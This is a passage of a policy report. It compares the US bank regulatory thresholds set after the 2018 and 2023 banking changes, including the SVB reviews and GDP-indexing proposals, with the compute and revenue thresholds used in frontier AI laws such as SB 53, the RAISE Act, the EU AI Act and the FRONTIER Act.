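Warren called the initial findings an attempt to "rewrite history". She had already objected to the firm in the June letter, in which she and Blumenthal pointed out that Quarles had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision, published that April, and had written an opening letter for the project in 2025. He had also given the firm an interview in 2023 and taken part in one of its public conversations in 2024. In July, Warren asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to investigate how Starling had won the contract.

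Starling's co-founder, Stephen Scott, answered the general charge of bias by saying that the investigation was about "facts, not politics" (Campbell 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Starling's connection to Quarles is still a problem, because one of the firm's tasks was to judge his influence on examiners. Warren and Blumenthal wrote that they did not know what role, if any, he had in the SVB review. They also quoted Starling's April report, which attributed recent bank failures to weak governance and "cultural drift". Starling had therefore published a cultural explanation five months before Bowman announced a similar one for the Federal Reserve.

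Barr and his team also had conflicts of interest. He was judging his predecessor's policies, and they were Federal Reserve staff examining their own agency. A finding that policymakers had made examiners timid took some of the blame off the examiners. The inspector general had less at stake and more time than Barr's team, so its partial agreement with Barr is stronger evidence than either his conclusion or Starling's preliminary denial.

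### Lower rules and slow examiners

The answers are easier to compare when the question is split into parts.

| Question | Barr review | Inspector general | Starling's initial findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did SVB face lighter rules because of the changes? | Yes | Yes, below $100 billion | Not one of the three questions |
| Did the changes make supervision lighter while SVB was below $100 billion? | Yes | Yes, along with other causes | Not one of the three questions |
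| Did the changes slow examiners once SVB had passed $100 billion? | Yes, in part | Yes, during the handover | No |
| Did Quarles's policies slow examiners? | A shift in policy did, in some cases | Not listed as a cause | No directive from him did |

The first two rows are consistent, because a law can reduce a bank's requirements without making its examiners hesitate. Starling could be right about the delay while Barr is right that the changes left SVB less resilient.

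The reviews do disagree on the third row, though they focus on different dates. Barr and the inspector general describe hesitation around the handover in 2021, while Starling's main finding is about inaction from March 2022 on. Some of the earlier hesitation probably carried over, because the enhanced standards did not apply until July 2022 and the new team was still short of staff. Bowman's summary, as reported, does not explain how Starling ruled this out.

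The disagreement over Quarles is partly about wording. Barr described a change in emphasis that made staff want more evidence before acting, and a senior official can cause that without giving a directive. Quarles's departure in October 2021 is weak evidence against his influence, since habits he encouraged could have outlasted him. But if the risk aversion was common before he arrived, as "longstanding" implies, it would be wrong to call him its main cause.

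The period that Starling emphasizes was important because SVB's unrealized losses on its securities grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than its $15.5 billion of capital. An order to sell long-dated bonds or restore the hedges in the spring of 2022 would have cost the bank far less than waiting did. However, SVB had increased its securities from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, mostly before Starling's starting date and while the lighter regime applied. A study of why examiners were slow in 2022 would not capture any effect the 2018 changes may have had on those purchases.

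There is also evidence that stricter rules alone would not have produced faster action. Barr's team concluded that the shortfall in SVB's internal liquidity stress tests broke a federal regulation and that supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy. Instead, supervisors accepted SVB's description of it as an "operational" problem. If the rule had taken effect earlier, they would have had more time to enforce it, but they would not have been more willing to do so.

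### What Starling could still settle

Starling has left its new evidence for later reports. Warren wrote in July, citing Politico, that the firm had asked to extend its contract to January 2027, partly because it had struggled to interview former officials and obtain documents. It also wanted the Federal Reserve to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it about the work.

Those interviews and documents could help to explain the delay. Messages about the postponed ratings might show whether examiners cited the 2018 changes, feared being overruled or thought SVB was sound. It would be more informative to compare how long examiners took to move from a finding to a downgrade before and after 2018, at SVB and at other banks. Similar times would support Starling's explanation, while a clear slowdown across banks after 2018 would support Barr's.

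Such evidence would not show how SVB would have invested its deposits under the old rules. Answering that question would require a separate study comparing the choices of similar banks above and below the thresholds. The question is also outside the scope of Starling's work for the Federal Reserve, which was to examine supervisory failures.

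## What happened to the bank thresholds after the failures?

Congress did not lower the $250 billion threshold after the 2023 failures. Regulators proposed stricter rules for banks above $100 billion that summer, but they never finalized the most important ones. One agency lowered one of its own thresholds from $250 billion to $100 billion, but less than a year and a half later, under new leadership, it scrapped the rules that used that threshold. By 2026, regulators and members of Congress were working to raise bank thresholds, mainly by tying them to the size of the economy.

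### Attempts to tighten the rules

On March 14, 2023, four days after SVB closed, Senator Warren and Representative Katie Porter introduced the Secure Viable Banking Act. It would have repealed the part of the 2018 Act that contains section 401, restoring the $50 billion threshold. Neither chamber voted on it. Republicans controlled the House, and only one House Republican had opposed the 2018 Act. In the Senate, the bill would have needed 60 votes, and several Democrats who had supported the 2018 Act, including Warner and Tester, were still in office.

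Regulators could tighten the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets without Congress. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a stricter way of calculating capital for all banks of that size. These banks would also have had to deduct unrealized losses on available-for-sale securities from their capital. A month later the agencies proposed that banks above $100 billion issue a minimum amount of long-term debt, which would absorb losses before depositors did. They had not finished either rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

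The 2023 capital proposal met heavy opposition. It would have raised the main capital requirement for the affected bank holding companies by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A softer version in 2024 would have meant a 9% increase for the global systemically important banks. In March 2026 the agencies issued new proposals that formally rescind the 2023 one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the new method of calculating capital would be compulsory only for banks in Categories I and II and optional for regional banks in Categories III and IV. The agencies estimated that the package would reduce the capital required of those regional banks by up to 5.2%.

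The 2026 package keeps one idea from 2023. Banks in Categories III and IV would have to count some unrealized losses in their capital. This would probably have changed little at SVB, because most of its unrealized losses were on held-to-maturity bonds.

Regulators did lower one threshold, for recovery plans, in which a bank explains how it would survive severe stress. In late 2024 the OCC extended its recovery planning guidelines from banks above $250 billion to those above $100 billion and required banks to test their plans. It rescinded the guidelines on March 31, 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould said that such planning by banks did "little to improve their ability to manage through stress". In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to reduce its own planning requirements for big banks, Sanneh (2026) reported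 in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*.

Timing explains part of this record. The OCC did not finish a fairly modest rule until about a year and a half after the failures, weeks before the 2024 election. The election changed who ran the agencies, so the reversals don't show that the banks' lobbying would have defeated the 2023 proposals under the old leadership.

### The OCC's proposal to go from $50 billion to $700 billion

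The OCC also has "heightened standards", which it wrote in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in average assets. A covered bank must have a detailed framework for managing risk, overseen by its board, with limits on concentrated exposures and a strategic plan covering at least three years. The 2018 Act did not change this threshold because the OCC had set it under its own powers.

On December 23, 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising its asset threshold for heightened oversight to $700 billion. The law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq that this would cut the number of organizations covered from 31 to five. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), gives the OCC's figures as a drop from 38 banks to eight. The counts probably differ because one organization can own several banks.

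The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considers highly complex or unusually risky. The smaller bank would be exempt until the OCC acted, as with the Federal Reserve's discretion under the 2018 Act. The OCC also asked whether to exempt well-capitalized and well-managed banks of any size. First Republic counted as well capitalized at every examination before it failed.

The OCC supervised none of the three banks that failed in 2023, so their failures don't show whether the OCC's standards work. Comments on the proposal closed on March 2, 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

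### How indexing works

Many of the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would index thresholds, usually to nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices. The calculation is simple:

new threshold = old threshold × (GDP now ÷ GDP then)

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles these figures, puts US nominal GDP at about $15.05 trillion in 2010 and $20.66 trillion in 2018. An indexed version of the original Dodd-Frank threshold would therefore have been:

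$50 billion × (20.66 ÷ 15.05) ≈ $68.6 billion

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, more than three and a half times what it would have been if it had been indexed to nominal GDP since 2010. Nominal GDP grew by about 4% a year over that period, and at that rate the indexed threshold would not have reached $250 billion until around 2050. Indexing would have exempted SVB only until 2020, when the threshold would have been about $71 billion and SVB grew from roughly $70 billion to more than $100 billion in assets.

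Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller argues in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that thresholds should be indexed to GDP rather than consumer prices. He argues that a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy, so a bank that grows only as fast as the economy has not become more dangerous. In 1930, Bank of America was the largest bank in the world with $6 billion in assets, which is now the size of a community bank. Consumer price indexes don't measure real economic growth, and the one used in several of the March 2026 proposals covers only what urban wage earners and clerical workers buy. Under that index, a $50 billion threshold set in 2010 would have risen to about $57 billion by 2018.

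Waller is right that a fixed threshold becomes stricter as the economy grows, but indexing also preserves any mistake in the original figure. The $50 billion threshold equaled 0.33% of GDP in 2010, while the $250 billion threshold equaled 1.2% in 2018. Continental Illinois, whose 1984 failure Simon Johnson had cited as a warning to senators, held assets worth about 1% of GDP. A threshold indexed from 2018 would permanently exclude a bank of that relative size from the automatic standards.

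The starting year also matters. Some thresholds have been fixed for decades, but Congress and the Federal Reserve set the $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion figures in 2018 and 2019. Starting the calculation from 2010 instead would give a threshold of about $100 billion today, well below the current $250 billion.

### The Federal Reserve's plan

The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* proposed in July 2025 to update some of the agency's own thresholds for inflation and adjust them in future. Bowman suggested indexing thresholds to nominal GDP in a speech to California bankers on January 7, 2026. In February, Bowman (2026) told senators that she supported raising "static and outdated statutory thresholds" because inflation and growth had brought small banks under laws meant for much larger ones.

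Reuters reported in September that the Federal Reserve was working on a plan that could let banks grow larger before they faced stricter capital, liquidity and stress-test rules. Bowman confirmed on October 6 that the Board would consider new asset thresholds later in the year, adjusted every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. She also planned a separate review of the large-bank categories. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) notes that her speech gave no replacement figures. She testified on December 1 that the threshold proposal was still in development.

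Outside estimates of GDP growth indicate the likely size of the changes. Risk Quantum, a finance data service, calculated in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* that GDP had grown by 41.8% since the Federal Reserve last updated its thresholds. Banking Dive reported that Vivek Juneja, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, measured growth of 49% from the end of 2018. The different starting dates probably account for most of the gap.

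| Current threshold | Category it begins | Raised by 41.8% | Juneja's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | IV | $142 billion | $140–150 billion |
| $250 billion | III | $355 billion | $350–370 billion |
| $700 billion | II | $993 billion | About $1 trillion |

A bank of SVB's size at failure would still be in Category IV under either estimate, but one of Signature's size would fall below it. Risk Quantum found that five banks would leave Category III and that two, Synchrony and Flagstar, would drop below the large-bank threshold. Flagstar was formerly New York Community Bancorp, whose chief executive had not wanted to "tiptoe" past $50 billion. The bank crossed $100 billion in 2023 after buying much of Signature, and a year later it needed about $1 billion from investors to restore confidence. Its difficulties are a reason to hesitate before exempting banks just above $100 billion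 from the stricter rules.

There is also new evidence of the cliff effect. Juneja believes that U.S. Bancorp has been selling and securitizing assets to delay reaching $700 billion. A higher threshold would remove U.S. Bancorp's incentive to do this, at least for a while, but would give the same incentive to a bank approaching $1 trillion.

Bowman presents the plan mainly as relief for small banks, and says that regulators have not updated some thresholds in four decades. One example is a 1979 rule on loans to bank insiders. The age of those figures is a good reason to update them, but the large-bank thresholds date only from 2018 and 2019. Jaret Seiberg of the investment bank TD Cowen called her approach "positive for large banks". The 2018 Act had also combined changes for community banks with a much larger exemption for regional ones.

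### Which thresholds need an act of Congress?

The Federal Reserve could make some of these changes alone. Others depend on Congress or on the other banking agencies.

| Threshold | What it controls | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Automatic enhanced prudential standards | Congress |
| $100 billion in the 2018 Act | Periodic Federal Reserve stress test; lower limit of the Federal Reserve's discretion | Congress |
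| $50 billion in section 165 | Risk committee at publicly traded companies | Congress |
| $100 billion in the 2019 rule | Standards that the Federal Reserve chose to reapply | Federal Reserve |
| $700 billion, and $75 billion for other risk indicators | Categories II and III | Federal Reserve for enhanced standards; all three agencies for their shared capital and liquidity rules |
| $50 billion in the OCC's guidelines | Heightened standards | OCC |

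If the Federal Reserve raised the Category IV threshold to $150 billion, a holding company with $120 billion in assets could stop running quarterly liquidity stress tests, because only the Federal Reserve's rule requires them. It would still face a periodic supervisory stress test and need a risk committee, because Congress requires both.

The $250 billion threshold appears both in the statute and in the definition of Category III. The Federal Reserve could start Category III at $350 billion, which would put a $300 billion company in Category IV. But section 165 would still require the company to have a living will and a yearly supervisory stress test, so regulators could not give it all the relief that Category IV banks get now.

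The thresholds Bowman described in December are in rules that only the Federal Reserve issues. The Federal Reserve shares the capital and liquidity categories with the OCC and the FDIC, and the three agencies proposed them together in *Proposed Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2018). If the Federal Reserve updated its own rules first, a bank could be in Category IV for stress tests and Category III for liquidity. Agencies can avoid this by acting together, but that usually takes longer.

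### Indexing bills and the effect of rounding

On the day of Bowman's January speech, House Republicans French Hill and Andy Barr announced the Main Street Capital Access Act, which would index bank asset thresholds to nominal GDP. Hill, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, wanted a permanent change to avoid the kind of "seesaw" between administrations that the OCC's recovery planning guidelines had gone through.

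Another House bill, H.R. 6553, would tie the thresholds in section 165 to nominal GDP, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes legislation. The Federal Reserve would have to adjust the thresholds by April 1, 2031, and every five years after that, raising them in proportion to the growth in nominal GDP between 2025 and the year before each adjustment. It would round amounts of $100 billion or more up to the next $50 billion, while smaller amounts would move in steps of $5 billion. The bill also tells the banking agencies to adjust thresholds in their own rules in a similar way and to aim for uniform figures.

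If nominal GDP grew by 4% a year, it would be 21.7% higher in 2030 than in 2025. Exact indexing would raise a $100 billion threshold to $121.7 billion, but the bill would round that up to the next multiple of $50 billion, which is $150 billion. The threshold would therefore rise by 50%, more than twice the growth in GDP. Rounding to the nearest $50 billion would leave it at $100 billion. Even if GDP grew by only 1% in total over the five years, the bill would raise the threshold to $150 billion.

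The table shows the $100 billion threshold over three adjustments with the same 4% growth. The last column shows a different design, which applies each five-year increase to the previous rounded figure.

| Adjustment | Exact indexing | H.R. 6553, from the original figure | Rounding up from the last rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $121.7 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 2036 | $148.0 billion | $150 billion | $200 billion |
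| 2041 | $180.1 billion | $200 billion | $250 billion |

H.R. 6553 always measures growth from 2025, which implies that each adjustment starts from the original threshold. Rounding up then makes increases happen earlier, but the rounding errors don't accumulate. Under the other design, each adjustment starts from the last rounded threshold, so the errors compound, and after 15 years the threshold is almost 40% higher than exact indexing would make it.

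The bill's rounding has less effect on small amounts. Under its $5 billion steps, the old Dodd-Frank threshold would have been rounded from $68.6 billion to $70 billion in 2018. With $50 billion steps, it would have been rounded to $100 billion.

The bill also allows the thresholds only to rise, since the Federal Reserve would adjust them only if GDP had grown. This restriction has little practical effect, because US nominal GDP has not fallen over any five-year period since the 1930s.

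In July 2026 the House passed a package of banking measures with votes from both parties. The package needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). Two months later, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, would introduce a bill to index bank thresholds. Until then, the Senate Banking Committee had spent most of its time on cryptocurrency.

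Democrats then won the November elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. Congress was due to adjourn within weeks, and members will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then, according to The Block's *House Committee advances Strategic Bitcoin Reserve bill with narrow path to passage* (2026), which is about a different bill. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, is seeking to chair it and has promised aggressive oversight of financial regulators, according to National Law Review's *Maxine Waters’ Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee*.

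The thresholds in statute will probably stay where they are for the next two years. Democratic control makes it harder to pass higher thresholds, although 16 Senate Democrats voted for the 2018 Act, and Trump would probably veto a bill to restore the $50 billion threshold. The Federal Reserve and the OCC can still raise the thresholds in their own rules.

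## How do frontier AI laws draw their thresholds, and who can move them?

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, and many add a revenue or spending test to decide which developers face the heavier duties. In California and New York, only the legislature can change these numbers. In the European Union, the European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill introduced in July 2026, would let one Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Dodd-Frank gave bank regulators a similar one-way power, which they never used.

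### Counting operations

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law's definitions, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in the original training and another 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute.

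New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same threshold and almost the same wording. So does the federal FRONTIER Act.

Developers can estimate their training compute from their hardware:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days and the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in less than three days.

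The lower European threshold also has a different legal effect. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The EU therefore combines a threshold with the kind of case-by-case judgment that the Financial Stability Oversight Council applies to nonbank financial firms.

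### Revenue and spending tests

The EU doesn't use a developer's size to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. California and New York use size only to decide how many duties a frontier developer has. Both states define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model.

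The revenue test makes a big difference in New York. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But only a large frontier developer has to:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
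- summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

The act's civil penalties, which the state's attorney general can seek, also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law but isn't subject to these penalties. California's penalty clause has the same limit.

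Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treated its definitions as broadly similar to those in the California and New York laws. That suggests SB 315 also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but its exact numbers could differ.

Anthropic proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) reported the same figures. A company with very little revenue would still be covered if it spent enough on research and development.

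In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft probably keeps the June thresholds, judging by how Anthropic has described it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language but added that it left out some things the company wanted, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the revenue and spending figures only as part of the June framework.

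Press coverage of the draft focused on the thresholds for when the government could block a model, not those for which developers the bill covers. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's.

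### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Cosponsor Scott Franklin (R-FL) said that tying the bill's coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

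The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published risk framework; a yearly outside audit of compliance with it; registration and fees; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
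| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a government-licensed independent organization, with a report at least every six months |

The audit for large developers checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed organization that assesses a very large developer must also judge whether the framework is good enough. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model from a developer in any tier.

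The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months. A company could become a large frontier developer with average revenue of just under $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million. It would also need to spend an average of about $333 million a year, so for most companies, being in this tier will depend on spending. The top tier requires averages of about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending.

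The bill requires these totals to be recalculated at the start of each month. A 36-month total changes slowly, so a company can't easily escape a tier by delaying a few invoices. But unlike the Federal Reserve's bank categories, the bill's definitions have no waiting period for leaving a tier.

Two of the bill's definitions leave it unclear what counts toward the totals. The bill counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. But it doesn't explain how to divide the cost of a data center used both to train models and to serve customers. The totals also include affiliates, which the bill defines by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. New York's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

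### Thresholds that only a legislature can change

California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change either of SB 53's thresholds. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry and academics, and whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it.

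The department's recommendations don't bind the legislature, but they will probably influence the debate. Under SB 53, the definitions should cover models at the frontier of AI development and developers with ample resources. As the largest models grow, this aim supports raising the compute threshold, even if a model trained with 10^26 operations is no less dangerous than before. The department could therefore follow its instructions and recommend exempting models that still pose a risk.

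New York gives its regulator a vaguer task. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, must produce a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act, but the report need not discuss the thresholds. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask more of developers already covered. But it has no express power to change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, so it could not easily change which developers are covered.

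When changing a threshold requires a new law, the change is more visible, but legislatures can still make it. New York's legislature has already replaced its original compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The $250 billion bank threshold is also in a statute, and Congress set it by raising an earlier figure.

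Anthropic's draft bill appears to leave threshold changes to Congress as well. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft as "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for the independent evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules, though Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. This criticism is mainly about safety standards, but an agency that can't set those probably can't change the coverage thresholds either.

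### The Commission's power to move its threshold both ways

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by consulting experts from the member states and then adopting a delegated act, a rule it writes under authority from the main law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new law.

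The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. For example, it could lower it to 10^24 operations if new training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, or raise it if models trained with 10^25 operations became common and harmless.

The AI Act sets no regular date for reviewing the threshold, and the words "when necessary" give the Commission a lot of discretion to wait. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a change.

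The Commission's power to designate individual models limits the damage from a bad threshold, because it could keep supervising a dangerous model after raising the general threshold. The Federal Reserve's discretion over banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets serves a similar purpose. In both cases, a firm below the threshold is exempt unless the regulator acts.

Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The threshold determines only who has these duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the incident-reporting duty is legally uncertain, which may partly explain why companies underreport. Someone who wanted to weaken the rules could therefore push for a narrow reading of what developers must report, without changing the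 threshold.

### A federal power that only raises thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. This official could raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for both upper tiers, but only after inviting public comment. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would not excuse earlier violations.

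The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether "an increase is warranted", and publish the decision with reasons. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to consider a decrease. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, likewise describes only a power to increase the thresholds.

This limit conflicts with the bill's standard, which requires the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The factors to consider include inflation and rising development costs, which could justify higher figures, and advances in algorithmic efficiency, which can justify a lower compute threshold because they let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations. But if the Under Secretary found that models trained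 with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the act.

States could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The bar would apply to duties on anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including developers below the federal thresholds. States could still enforce general laws and rules on matters such as child safety, but if a higher federal threshold released a developer from federal duties, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to it again.

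A higher compute threshold would have the widest effect, because provisions throughout the bill depend on the definition of a frontier model. The transparency report and incident reporting requirements would no longer apply to a model that fell below the new threshold, and the Secretary of Commerce could no longer suspend it in an emergency. Raising the spending threshold would only move some developers to a lower tier.

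Dodd-Frank's power to raise the $50 billion threshold was narrower than the FRONTIER Act's power, which belongs to one official and covers every tier. Dodd-Frank's needed two regulatory bodies to act and covered only some of the standards. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory review would also give companies a regular occasion to ask for an increase. However, the official would have to explain any increase publicly in terms of catastrophic risk, which Congress did not have to do when it chose $250 billion in 2018.

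### The thresholds compared

The Anthropic row gives the thresholds in the June framework.

| Law or bill | Thresholds | Who can change them | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in yearly revenue for large developers | Legislature | Up or down | State department recommends updates every year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in yearly revenue for large developers | Legislature | Up or down | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended updates |
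| Illinois, SB 315 | Definitions broadly similar to California's and New York's | Legislature | Up or down | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations as a presumption; individual models can be designated | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | When necessary; no fixed interval |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending for large developers; $5 billion and $10 billion for very large ones, over 36 months | Under Secretary of Commerce, by rule | Up only | At least every two years |
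| | | Congress | Up or down | None required |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 operations, and $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Probably only Congress | Up or down | Unclear |

### One developer under every regime

Suppose a new company with no affiliates started in January 2026. By the end of the year it had trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earned $400 million from AI products and spent $2 billion on AI development. It offers the model in Europe and throughout the United States. Because this was its first year, its totals for the calendar year and for the previous 36 months are the same. The table shows where the company would stand under each regime in January 2027 if both federal proposals were also law and their grace periods were over. The table covers each regime separately because either federal proposal would displace much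 of the state laws.

| Regime | Status | What follows | Smallest increase in a threshold that would reduce its duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer, but not large | Basic transparency and incident reports | Compute threshold tripled to 3 × 10^26 |
| New York | Frontier developer, but not large | The same, with no civil penalty under the act | Compute threshold tripled to 3 × 10^26 |
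| Illinois | Probably a frontier developer, but not large | Probably similar | Probably the same |
| EU | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Model evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Compute threshold raised thirtyfold, with no designation |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | Risk framework, yearly audit and registration, plus the basic duties | Spending threshold raised to just over $2 billion |
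| Anthropic's proposal | Covered because of its spending | Safety testing, published results and independent evaluation | Spending threshold doubled to $2 billion |

The company's duties vary widely from place to place, even though its model is the same. Its revenue is $100 million below the threshold for the heavier state duties. The FRONTIER Act would require far more of it than California or New York does, so replacing their laws with the Act would still increase the company's duties. If the Under Secretary later raised the spending threshold above $2 billion, the company would lose most of the extra duties, and the states could not restore them.

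If the company's revenue rose to $510 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in California and New York in January 2028. If its revenue and spending instead stayed the same for three years, its 36-month totals would reach $1.2 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending. It would still be in the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act, since the top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

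Now suppose the company had no products and no revenue but still spent $2 billion. California and New York would treat it as before. The FRONTIER Act would drop it to the lowest tier, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. It would no longer need a risk framework or an audit, though it would have trained the same model. Anthropic's proposal would still cover it, because either revenue or spending is enough, and the EU would still presume that its model posed systemic risk.

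## Has lobbying already raised AI thresholds?

Nobody has raised the main AI threshold. President Joe Biden set it at 10^26 operations in an October 2023 executive order, and California, New York and the sponsors of the main federal bills have kept that figure. Legislators have narrowed their laws in other ways, mostly by adding cost or revenue tests and by reserving the heaviest duties for larger companies. AI companies lobbied against several of these bills, but the public record seldom shows who asked for a particular change. Since the November 2026 elections, the pressure in Congress has been toward stricter rules.

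A law that uses a threshold can lose reach in four ways. Legislators can raise the number, as Congress did for banks in 2018. They can add a second condition, such as revenue, so that fewer companies meet both. They can move a duty to a higher tier, which frees companies below that tier from the duty without changing the threshold. Finally, a new law or a new president can displace the rule altogether.

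### From SB 1047 to SB 53

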